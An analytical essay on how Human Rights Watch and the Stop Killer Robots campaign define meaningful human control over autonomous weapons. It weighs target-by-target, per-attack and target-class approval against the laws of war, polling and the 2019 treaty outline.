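# Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots on human approval of autonomous weapon targets

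## The campaign, the weapons it opposes and the rules of war

Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates human rights abuses, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, want governments to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons. These weapons use sensors and software to find and strike targets that no person has individually chosen. The treaty would require "meaningful human control" over them, the campaign's phrase for control that is more than a formality, and ban those without it. The campaign also wants a separate ban on autonomous systems that target people. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. The CCW's latest conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the talks will continue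 until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

The phrase "meaningful human control" leaves open what exactly the human has to decide. Suppose that an enemy tank company is moving through a valley, and that a commander has a dozen small armed aircraft which can circle overhead, recognise tanks by their heat and shape, and dive on them. (The usual name for such a set of sensor signs is a target profile.)

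The commander could insist on approving targets one by one. Each aircraft would send back a picture of the vehicle it had found and wait until an operator had looked at it and ordered the strike, so attacking twelve tanks would require twelve separate decisions.

Or she could approve a single attack with set limits. She studies the valley, learns that the farms are empty and the road is closed, and sends in the aircraft for the next thirty minutes to hit only tanks, and nothing beyond the ridge. She has judged that attacking the tanks in this valley at this hour is lawful and worthwhile, though nobody checks each tank before an aircraft hits it. This is attack-by-attack judgment, and one such decision may cover many targets.

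Or she could approve only a class of target. She authorises strikes on tanks, launches the aircraft over the whole province and leaves them there for a week. The sensors and software determine which tanks the aircraft strike, where and when.

If a bus full of refugees is beside one of the tanks, an operator using target-by-target approval has a chance of seeing it, provided the picture is good and there is time to look. A commander approving a bounded attack would see the bus if it was there when she checked, but would miss it if it arrived ten minutes later. With class approval, no one would have considered that location.

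Rules on this subject are hard to write partly because the aircraft are identical in all three cases. A bounded attack also turns into class approval gradually. If the half hour is extended to a day and the valley to a district, at some point the commander no longer knows anything specific about what the weapons will encounter. The technology doesn't determine where that point is, so a treaty would have to define it.

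### Who is speaking

The campaign's main documents come from three bodies, in different combinations. Human Rights Watch wrote the early reports with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, where students do legal work supervised by practising lawyers. Their joint list, *Reviewing the Record*, contains nine reports from November 2012 to August 2018. The subjects include a US Defense Department directive, human rights law in policing, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a robot's actions, and the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent.

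The third body, the coalition, formed in October 2012, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Our team*, and launched in London in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with Human Rights Watch as "initial coordinator". Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch did that job until March 2021, according to her Human Rights Watch profile, *Mary Wareham*. A steering committee of international and national organisations and one regional network, rather than Human Rights Watch alone, took the main decisions, according to an account the campaign gave while Wareham was coordinator.

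Several of the campaign's founding members had worked on the bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and its first demand followed that pattern by calling for a "preemptive and comprehensive ban". The pattern fits autonomous weapons imperfectly because an inspector can identify a landmine by examining it, but the campaign calls a weapon "fully autonomous" when it lacks human control, which may change from one day to the next in the same aircraft.

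By November 2013, only seven months after the campaign's launch, 117 states had agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons the following May, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*.

Nicole van Rooijen, who came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), has been the coalition's executive director since January 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* describes over 300 member organisations in more than 70 countries, a new independent secretariat in Geneva and a wider mandate. The coalition now also works on AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems, which can include software that proposes targets for a person to approve. Such software can formally preserve human approval of each target, so the decision to work on it suggests that the coalition does not regard clicking to approve each target as enough by itself.

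Human Rights Watch remains a member of Stop Killer Robots and still campaigns under its own name, most recently in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which it published days before the November conference.

Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at both Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, worked on nearly all of these texts. She was the principal author of the nine joint reports and, with her students' help, prepared the treaty outline that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published in 2019, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2020) says that her team worked on the proposal with the coalition for a year, analysed government positions, and consulted lawyers, ethicists and technology experts. She was still delivering statements at the UN talks in January 2026, according to Human Rights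 Watch's topic page, *Killer Robots*. Changes in wording between 2012 and 2019 therefore probably reflect changes of audience and thinking more than a change of author, though a coalition paper also has to satisfy the coalition's members.

### In, on and out of the loop

*Losing Humanity*, the first of the joint reports, sorted robotic weapons by the human's role once the weapon is running. A weapon with a human in the loop can select a target and apply force only when a person commands it. A weapon with a human on the loop does both by itself while a person watches and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop does both without any human involvement.

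The 2012 report counted every out-of-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous, along with any on-the-loop weapon whose human supervision is so limited that it is effectively out of the loop. If one operator in the valley example had a stop button for all twelve aircraft and two seconds' warning before each dive, she would formally be on the loop but could do almost nothing in practice, so the aircraft would count as fully autonomous weapons. When it released the report, Human Rights Watch said that most armed forces promised to keep some human oversight for the immediate future, but that the effectiveness of that oversight was questionable.

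This was a sensible decision, because otherwise any army could avoid a ban by seating someone in front of a screen. But "so limited" is a matter of degree, and the report's categories do not specify how much supervision is enough.

The campaign's slogans were stricter than its definition. At the 2013 launch, Steve Goose, then director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, said that for decisions on the battlefield a human should "always be 'in-the-loop'". Under the report's categories, this means a human must command every use of force, which is close to approving each target. Yet the ban that the coalition called for on the same day covered weapons able to "select and attack targets without any human intervention". It would not cover a weapon with a well-placed supervisor who has time to intervene, even though that weapon would not meet Goose's standard.

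People used the phrase "in-the-loop" loosely at the time. Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch said the directive required, for now, a human "in-the-loop" for decisions to use lethal force, and welcomed it as in effect the world's first moratorium. But the directive's own standard was "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is much more flexible.

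By 2018 the definition had changed. *Heed the Call*, the last of the nine joint reports, describes fully autonomous weapons as able to "select and engage targets without meaningful human control". To select and engage means to determine what to attack and then apply force to it. The newer wording covers the case of the operator with the useless stop button without a special rule. It may also permit an attack that a commander has seriously judged without viewing every tank, which Goose's sentence seems to exclude.

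The loop categories also do not fully distinguish what a human must decide. They separate target-by-target approval from the rest well enough, since the operator who orders each strike is in the loop, but they do not separate a bounded attack from class approval. In both, the commander is on the loop if she can still call the aircraft back and out of it if she cannot. The two differ in how much she knew about the valley before launch, which the categories leave out because they are based on what happens after launch.

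The proposed ban would not cover remotely piloted drones, which keep a human in the loop. A distant pilot watches a video feed, chooses the target and decides when to fire. Human Rights Watch has severely criticised particular drone killings, but it treats them as wrongful uses of a weapon and does not ask for a ban on armed drones. *Heed the Call* describes fully autonomous weapons as an unacceptable step beyond drones because no human would make the final decision about force "in individual attacks". That wording refers to individual attacks rather than individual targets. The distinction between drones and fully autonomous weapons depends on control rather than the airframe, so new software could turn a piloted drone into the kind of weapon that the campaign opposes.

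### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, applies to every version of the valley attack. The most relevant text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States has never ratified it but accepts the rules of distinction and proportionality as binding customary law.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only lawful targets. Even a uniformed soldier is no longer a lawful target when surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

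Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It does not forbid all civilian deaths, and it gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gains. Someone has to make that judgment before the attack, using the information available then.

Approving a target class in advance is easier to reconcile with the rule of distinction than with the rule of proportionality. A commander can say beforehand, with fair confidence, that an enemy tank is a lawful target, but not that destroying one will be proportionate, because that depends on whether the tank is in an empty field or outside a hospital.

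Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a defensive system that returns fire is also attacking. The definition sets no size, so an attack can be a single shot or a barrage against several positions. The protocol requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify targets and weigh civilian harm, so humans have fewer decisions to make when each attack covers more.

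The protocol sets one outer limit, which is that attackers may not bombard a town as though several clearly separate military objectives inside it were a single objective. It has no equivalent rule for open country. Several governments, including Britain's, declared on ratifying the protocol that they would measure military advantage over an attack as a whole, not over its isolated parts. The strictness of a demand for human judgment in each attack therefore depends on how states interpret "attack".

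In cases that no treaty covers, the Martens Clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed the original version at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the rights of people under foreign occupation. In an article for Human Rights Watch (2018), Docherty called the clause a legal and moral standard for judging new technology that existing treaties do not cover.

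Experts disagree about how much legal force the Martens Clause has, as Human Rights Watch and the clinic explain in *Heed the Call*. Some read it only as a reminder that an act is not lawful just because no treaty forbids it. Others hold that it is itself a source of law, so a weapon that offends humanity or public conscience is illegal for that reason alone. The jurist Antonio Cassese took it as a guide for interpreting other rules in cases of doubt. The two organisations commit themselves only to the view that states must take humanity and public conscience into account when they assess a new weapon. Read that way, the clause gives governments a reason to make new law but does not show that the weapons are already illegal.

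### The documents by date

- **19 November 2012:** *Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic. Fifty pages, with the loop categories and the first call for a ban.
- **April 2016:** *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, by the same two bodies. A short paper calling for such control over "the selection and engagement of targets".
- **21 August 2018:** *Heed the Call*, again by the two bodies, on the Martens Clause.
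- **November 2019:** *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, the coalition's treaty outline.
- **Spring 2020:** a companion to the outline, in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) answers frequently asked questions about it.
- **2025:** *A Hazard to Human Rights*, by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, on autonomous weapons and digital decision-making.

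## Why Human Rights Watch wants human judgment in each attack

In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, an April 2016 paper for CCW delegates, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic wrote, "Humans should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations." This standard rules out approving only a class of targets, but it does not obviously rule out a single approval for the half-hour attack in the valley.

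Later texts kept the word "attacks". In December 2016, Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* called for control "over the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks", which leaves open whether a human must select every target. *Heed the Call* repeated "individual attacks" in 2018. In April 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Sweden Should Oppose Killer Robots* still described humans as making "the final decisions on specific attacks". The April 2016 memorandum is stricter in places. It argues that a commander could be liable because he or she "would choose when weapons fire on targets", which seems to mean that the commander orders each shot.

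The argument behind these phrases took shape between 2012 and 2018, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Every attack must satisfy the rules of distinction and proportionality.
2. Both rules call for judgments about circumstances that nobody can fully foresee when building or launching a weapon.
3. Machines cannot make those judgments reliably.
4. When a weapon acting on its own kills unlawfully, there is usually nobody whom a court could fairly punish.
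5. Only someone who can feel compassion and understand what a life is worth should decide to take one.
6. A human must therefore decide on the use of force in each attack, and governments should ban weapons that work without such a decision.

Better engineering could overturn the claim about reliability, but the claim about compassion and the worth of a life would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch treats the lack of anyone to punish as another problem that technology cannot fix. That is only partly right, because if a machine never killed unlawfully, there would be no crime to punish.

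### Distinction and the toy guns

*Losing Humanity* illustrated the problem of distinction with a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a fully autonomous weapon might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals. Where fighters wear no uniform, a soldier often has to read people's intentions to judge who is a lawful target. The report argued that humans can read intentions because they identify with other people.

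This example supports requiring human approval of each target, at least when the targets are people, which is stricter than requiring human judgment in each attack. The mother appears seconds before the shot, so an officer who had approved the attack half an hour earlier would not know about her. Only someone looking at these three people at that moment could save them. The example is a weaker argument for approving each target in the tank company, because a tank can be recognized by its shape, although its crew may be trying to surrender.

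Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already offered a technical answer in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). His "ethical governor" is software that reviews each strike a weapon's targeting system proposes before the weapon can fire. It first checks whether the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid the strike, and whether the robot's orders require it. It then estimates the strike's military value and the likely damage to civilians, and blocks it if the damage is too great. Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, though not perfectly, because soldiers sometimes kill out of fear, anger or revenge. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire when the situation is unclear.

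Human Rights Watch replied in *Making the Case* that nobody was likely to ever build such a governor. It added that artificial moral judgment would not make a machine a moral agent, because it would still have no consciousness or free will and could not be at fault. Neither reply addresses Arkin's comparison. If robots with governors killed fewer civilians than frightened young soldiers do, their lack of free will would be a reason to reject them only for someone who already believed that a moral agent must make any decision to kill.

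### Proportionality and the empty desert

The proportionality test most clearly supports human judgment in each attack, because the law applies it to individual attacks. The usual standard is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. In *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch argues that the answer depends on conditions at the time of the attack, so deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack. A commander who weighed civilian harm only at deployment would have to rely on the manufacturer's predictions of how the weapon would react to events neither had foreseen.

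By this reasoning nobody has to weigh each tank separately, as long as what the commander knows about the valley is still current.

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at the US Naval War College, answered *Losing Humanity* in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He accused the critics of confusing an unlawful weapon with an unlawful use of a weapon. A system that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may still be lawful where there are no civilians, as in a tank battle in a remote desert. On proportionality, he pointed out that armed forces already use a formal procedure to estimate civilian harm, which a machine could also follow. Military advantage would be harder for a machine to judge, but humans could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target in advance and adjust it as the battle changed.

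Human Rights Watch compares the desert example with the history of cluster munitions. Defenders of cluster munitions also described a lawful strike on a lone military target in an unpopulated desert, but armies then used the weapons in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. It is fair to predict that armies would use autonomous weapons in populated areas too, and this is a good reason for a ban. But it does not show that the desert attack itself lacks human judgment. A commander who has checked that a stretch of desert has no civilians, and attacks the tanks there within the hour, has made the decision about an individual attack that the 2016 memorandum calls for. The two sides are closer on that case than they sound, and disagree mainly about whether armies would use the weapons only in unpopulated areas.

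Human Rights Watch objects to programmed limits on the grounds that weighing lives against military gains is partly an ethical choice, which a machine should not make. But a commander who orders a weapon to strike nothing with a civilian nearby has made the ethical choice herself. The weapon then only has to detect civilians, so the objection depends on how reliably it can do that.

### Who answers for an unlawful death

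Suppose one of the aircraft destroys a school bus that it has classified as a tank. *Making the Case* considers whom a court might blame. The commander did not order an attack on a bus. The doctrine of command responsibility punishes superiors who knew, or should have known, of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it, but a machine cannot commit a crime because it has no criminal intent. The programmer neither intended nor foresaw the strike. In the United States, the manufacturer is generally immune from civil suits if it followed the government's specifications. Human Rights Watch objects that a no-fault compensation scheme would pay victims without establishing that anyone had wronged them.

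Schmitt replied that humans can be responsible for a weapon even when they do not control a particular engagement. A commander who sends a weapon into a town knowing that it cannot recognise civilians commits a crime. This does not settle who is responsible when a careful commander's well-tested weapon fails in a way that nobody expected. But ordinary missiles also go astray without anyone being guilty. The accountability argument would justify a ban only if autonomous weapons made such blameless disasters much more common. That is plausible for weapons that choose their own targets, but the reports do not demonstrate it.

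The April 2016 memorandum proposes closing the gap by making meaningful human control a legal requirement. A court could then convict a commander for using any weapon without that control, even if the weapon had killed no one unlawfully. This would work if the law required human judgment in each attack, because the court could ask what the commander knew about the valley and how long she released the aircraft for.

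The memorandum also cites precedents, which support different amounts of control. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control. The soldier approves each explosion, though not each person it kills. A 1907 Hague convention allowed unanchored contact mines at sea only if they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control. It therefore allowed a weapon to operate briefly without anyone controlling it, as in the half-hour attack in the valley. Human Rights Watch also cites a standard for control over an operation, which is usually larger than an attack. To hold a state responsible for violations by an armed group it supports, the International Court of Justice has required that the state had "effective control" over the specific operation in which they occurred.

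### What AI can do in 2026

When it released *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch said in *Ban Killer Robots* (2012) that autonomous weapons "would inherently lack human qualities" that protect civilians. Much of the case for human judgment from 2012 to 2018 assumed that a robot would follow rules written in advance and be unable to handle situations its programmers had not imagined.

Current AI systems instead learn from enormous numbers of examples and can handle many scenes that no one planned for. Given a clear video of the mother and her children, a general-purpose model from 2026 can usually identify that she is frightened, that the children are playing and that the guns may be toys. *Making the Case* called it "not credible to assume a solution will be found" to the problem of replicating human judgment about who is a lawful target, but that claim now looks wrong where it concerns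 interpreting a scene.

The claim has held up better for weapons. An aircraft over the valley has to look through smoke and from bad angles. If the enemy jams its radio link, it may have to rely on a small onboard computer, and the enemy will also try to fool it. It has to be right nearly every time, not just once in a demonstration. Nobody has publicly shown that a weapon can be that reliable in combat with civilians present.

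The best recent evidence comes from software that helps people choose targets. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes tools that locate people through mobile phone data. Signals from phone masts give only an approximate position and cannot show who is carrying the phone. Other tools search a population for people who resemble known fighters. Because these faults lie in the data, they would still affect a more intelligent model, or a person who approved each target using only the software's output.

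The report also cites a test in which an AI model would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More data only increased the model's confidence. Hardly any human would make this mistake, though one model's failure doesn't show how common such errors are in 2026.

Progress in AI has meanwhile strengthened another of Human Rights Watch's arguments. *Making the Case* argued that human control means little if a weapon is unpredictable, and that software which learns is especially hard to predict. It was answering critics who thought it enough for humans to control a weapon's design and deployment. Israel had similarly argued at the CCW that human judgment already enters during design, testing and deployment. *A Hazard to Human Rights* adds that operators cannot trace how a deep-learning system reached a decision,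 and so cannot foresee or prevent its errors, which is still broadly true. A weapon built with today's AI might well recognise the mother where the robot of 2012 would not, yet nobody might be able to explain why it shot someone else. A commander can learn from testing how often a weapon errs, which is useful, but cannot learn when it will make an error.

In 2025, Human Rights Watch still found it "implausible that such systems could ever carry out the tasks" that the right to life requires. That claim is too strong. The evidence supports distrust of today's weapons around civilians, but it gives little basis for concluding that future weapons could never make these judgments.

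### Compassion and dignity

*Heed the Call* relies more on arguments that better software would not answer. One is that compassion sometimes leads soldiers to do better than the law of war requires, such as by taking a prisoner when they could lawfully have shot him. A machine that obeyed the law perfectly could still take every lawful shot. *Making the Case* adds the political argument that troops may refuse an order to fire on their own people but robots would not, a problem that gets worse as robots become more reliable.

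The evidence for natural restraint is weaker than the reports suggest. They quote Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger, on an "intense resistance" to killing. His book *On Killing* (1995) drew heavily on the army historian S. L. A. Marshall's claim that most American riflemen in the Second World War did not fire at the enemy. Historians have seriously questioned whether Marshall had the data to support this. Human Rights Watch accepts that there is "some merit" in the point that robots would be free of fear and anger. The reports don't establish whether soldiers save more people out of compassion than they kill out of fear and anger.

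In *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch argues that dignity depends on how the decision to kill is made, rather than on the result. It borrows two questions from Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings: whether autonomous weapons can target properly and, if they can, whether machines should hold the power of life and death. On this view, a machine wrongs even an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have killed, because it cannot understand what a life is worth. *A Hazard to Human Rights* states that the concern would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

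*Heed the Call* says that a killing undermines dignity if the killer does not consider "the worth of the individual victim". Taken literally, this requires more than a decision about each attack. The commander who approved the attack in the valley did not consider the tank crews one by one, and a gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it. Either much of ordinary warfare undermines dignity, or it is enough for a person to understand that the attack will kill people and accept responsibility for it. The second reading fits the campaign's wording about attacks, but it means that dignity does not require anyone to consider each victim.

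Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist whom Human Rights Watch quotes on robots' inability to empathise, raised a related doubt in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019). She accepted that these weapons offend dignity in several ways but found that other weapons do too. She also thought the concept of dignity ambiguous, and advised opponents of the weapons not to rely on it alone. Human Rights Watch's reports have always raised legal and practical objections as well. If an autonomous weapon were nearly perfect, though, most of those objections would no longer apply, and the case against it would depend much more on dignity.

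The disagreement is sharpest if the machine would save lives. If villagers faced a one in ten chance of being killed by mistake when soldiers cleared their valley, but one in a hundred when machines did it, many would choose the machines. *Making the Case* quotes with approval Heyns's view that the moral question is "an overriding consideration" that no level of technical competence could outweigh. Readers who find this view hard to accept will probably support human judgment only as long as humans judge better than machines.

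### The 2025 restatement

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (April 2025) moved the case into human rights law, which applies in peace as well as war, as Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) explains. The report places the older arguments about distinction and proportionality under the right to life, treats dignity as a principle of its own, and presents the accountability gap as a breach of the right to a remedy. It also adds arguments about peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy to the case about war. The privacy argument is that developers would need mass surveillance to train the weapons. The report also objects to reducing people to data points, which is a ground for the separate ban on targeting people.

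Including the police changes what the human must decide. Police officers may use lethal force only when it is necessary, proportionate to the threat and a last resort to protect life. They must meet that test for each person they use it against, so policing has no equivalent of an attack that covers a dozen targets. Human Rights Watch cites Heyns and another UN rapporteur, Maina Kiai, who came very close to requiring target-by-target approval when they wrote that officials policing assemblies must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

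Incoming missiles are at the other end of the scale, and leave no time for a person to approve each shot. *Making the Case* accepted "automatic" defences that follow a fixed sequence in a structured setting, and described them as more predictable than fully autonomous ones. In practice, this means a person approves a class of targets. Human Rights Watch's reasoning therefore requires personal control of each use of force against a protester, but much less control against a rocket. Requiring human judgment in "individual attacks" is a compromise between the two that suits conventional battle best.

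Human Rights Watch's wording in 2026 is broader again. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* warns against removing meaningful human control from "decisions about the use of force", which could cover decisions about a target, an attack or a whole campaign.

### What the polls asked

Human Rights Watch uses opinion polls as evidence of the "public conscience" in the Martens Clause. *Heed the Call* cites the surveys of 2013, 2015 and 2017 in the table below. Ipsos, the polling company that ran the 2017 survey, repeated it for the campaign and published the results in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) and *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

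| Survey | Sample | Opposed | Subject of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,000 Americans | 55% | The "trend toward using" fully autonomous weapons |
| 2015 | 1,002 people from 54 countries | 56% | Developing and using them |
| 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | 56% | Using them |
| 2018 | Adults in 26 countries | 61% | Using them in war |
| 2020–21 | 20,505 adults in 28 countries | 61% | Using them in war |

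Opposition is steady and widespread, though not universal. In the 2018 survey, 50% of Indians supported the weapons, while 78% of Turks opposed them. Findings from small samples deserve less weight. The 2015 survey had about 19 people per country. Human Rights Watch has highlighted the 73% opposition among active-duty troops in the 2013 poll. But such troops make up less than 1% of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 would normally include fewer than ten.

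People's reasons for opposing the weapons match the moral argument better than the technical one. In the 2020–21 survey, 66% of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% said that they would be unaccountable, and 42% mentioned technical failure, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021).

Human Rights Watch concedes in *Heed the Call* that answers depend on the question, and that polls alone are not enough to measure conscience. In survey experiments for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became markedly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and to use them if that would protect American troops. A 2025 Gallup poll found 48% of Americans against developing AI-enabled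 weapons and 39% in favour, but opinion shifted once people believed that another country was working on them, as Axios reported in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). If opposition changes with what rivals do, it looks more like a policy preference than a settled moral conviction.

None of the surveys in the table included a question about human approval of each target. The 2020–21 question, which Human Rights Watch published in full, described weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention" and contrasted them with drones, "where humans select and attack targets". Respondents could not say whether they would accept a commander approving a limited attack on whatever tanks are in a valley.

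Two American polls came closer in early 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Defense Department memo that January had apparently dropped the department's requirement for appropriate human judgment. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported that in February, 49% of Americans favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and 21% favoured deployment.

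In the March poll, reported in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), 53% of respondents said a human operator should "definitely" have to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system "can kill a target". Another 20% said "probably", and 12% were against. The group that commissioned the poll campaigns on AI policy, but the question is plain and the sample of 2,200 adults is respectable. The phrase "a target" suggests that each target would need its own approval. But the question did not include the option of a single approval for a limited attack. It also did not mention that waiting for an operator might lead to soldiers' deaths, and that kind of detail changed people's answers in Horowitz's experiments.

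## What the 2019 treaty proposal would require of human control

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' 2019 outline, *Key Elements of a Treaty*, lists what a treaty should contain and leaves the exact wording to the states that would negotiate it. Unlike the polls, the outline covers the case of a commander who approves one limited attack.

### Scope and obligations

The treaty would apply to weapons that select and engage targets using sensors, meaning that "the object to be attacked is determined by sensor processing, not by humans". This scope includes many weapons that the campaign does not oppose, such as a warship's automatic gun for shooting down missiles, and falling within it does not make a weapon illegal. The campaign wanted states to examine every weapon that works this way, so that a narrow definition would not leave out any dangerous kind.

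States would first accept a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control "over the use of force". The obligation would govern conduct rather than particular machines, because nobody can predict what engineers will build. It would cover police forces as well as armies, and would guide the interpretation of the treaty's more specific rules.

The treaty would prohibit developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature work without the required human control. The main example is a system too complex for its users to understand, perhaps because it applies force based on machine learning or can change critical settings without human permission. The proposal also suggests a separate prohibition on systems that target people.

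That example no longer fits well, because engineers now normally build software that recognises vehicles by training it on data. The 2019 outline describes the effects of these complex systems as "unpredictable and inexplicable", while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote "unpredictable or inexplicable" in its February 2020 list of frequently asked questions (FAQ). A thoroughly tested tank recogniser might be predictable enough to be allowed under the wording with "and", but it would probably fail under the wording with "or", because nobody can fully explain its individual decisions.

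Positive obligations would cover all other weapons within the treaty's scope. States would have to ensure that their forces used these weapons only with meaningful human control, so using the same aircraft could be legal in one attack and illegal in another. A treaty might require operators to understand a weapon before activating it, and set minimum standards of predictability and reliability. "In addition, or alternatively", it might limit how long and over what area a weapon may operate. Taken literally, "alternatively" would let states choose reliability standards and set no limit on area. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, submitted in May 2020, omits the words "or alternatively".

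### The components of control

The outline breaks meaningful human control into components of three kinds:

- Decision-making components concern what the operator knows: the surroundings in which the weapon will operate, how it functions and what it might identify as a target. They also include enough time to deliberate.
- Technological components are features of the weapon, namely predictability, reliability, the ability to send relevant information to the operator, and a way for a human to intervene after activation.
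- Operational components limit the weapon's use. They cover the delay between the human's legal assessment and the use of force, how long the weapon operates, the size and nature of the area, and the types of target.

According to the outline, "none of these components are independently sufficient". Restricting a weapon to a small area does not help an operator who does not know what is in that area, and a stop button is useless if she cannot see what the weapon is about to hit.

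It is less clear whether any component is necessary. In 2019 the campaign left open, for further study, which components a treaty should require. By June 2020, Docherty (2020) wanted a treaty to incorporate such components as "prerequisites" (*The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*). If every component were a prerequisite, the treaty would ban a missile that cannot be recalled after launch and whose sensors make the final selection of a target, even when a pilot fired it at a warship she had identified in an otherwise empty stretch of sea.

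The operational components are also in tension with *Heed the Call*, which in 2018 rejected limits on location as a substitute for a ban. The 2019 outline counts the same limits towards establishing that a human is in control. The two positions are logically compatible, because a weapon without human control would still be unacceptable if it were confined to a desert. But a weapon that might have looked like a confined killer robot in 2018 could now qualify as under human control if its operator also understands it and knows the area.

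### Why "control" rather than "judgment"

The campaign chose the word "control" partly to distinguish its position from that of the United States, whose directive refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the 2023 revision of the directive kept that phrase, which has been central to the US position at the UN.

In its FAQ, the campaign objects that judgment is only a thought process, whereas someone with control can also make the machine carry out her decision. A commander who weighed an attack carefully and then released a weapon that nobody could predict or recall would have exercised judgment but have little control. The campaign also rejects "intervention" as too weak. The International Court of Justice held that American funding of rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful intervention but did not give the United States effective control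 over what they did.

More control is not always better. A gunner who steers a missile by hand has more control over it than one who picks a tank and lets the missile home in on it, but the homing missile may hit the intended tank more often. Docherty treats control as broad enough to include judgment and intervention, so the choice of the word "control" matters less than the rules attached to it.

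The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else stop or get further input. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends to cover a whole province for a week could comply. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles are exempt.

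The directive's glossary, however, distinguishes approving an attack from approving a class of target more clearly than *Key Elements* does. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. "A particular formation of enemy tanks" is such a group, but a particular model of tank is not. A weapon that doesn't meet this definition only needs senior approval and is not banned. Whether a weapon meets it can also depend on how crews use the weapon rather than on its hardware. A homing missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the likelihood that its sensors will encounter only the targets an operator has selected.

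These rules may not last, because in June 2026 the Trump administration gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment.

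### How much one approval may cover

The 2019 outline does not require a human to approve each target. Such a requirement would ban weapons whose sensors determine what to hit, and the outline's positive obligations would then make little sense, because they regulate those weapons.

The campaign's earlier language was stricter. In 2016 it called for human control over both target selection and "every individual attack or use of force" (Wareham 2016, *Report on Activities*). The 2019 proposal's general obligation mentions only "the use of force", though the FAQ still calls for substantive human control over "selecting and engaging targets".

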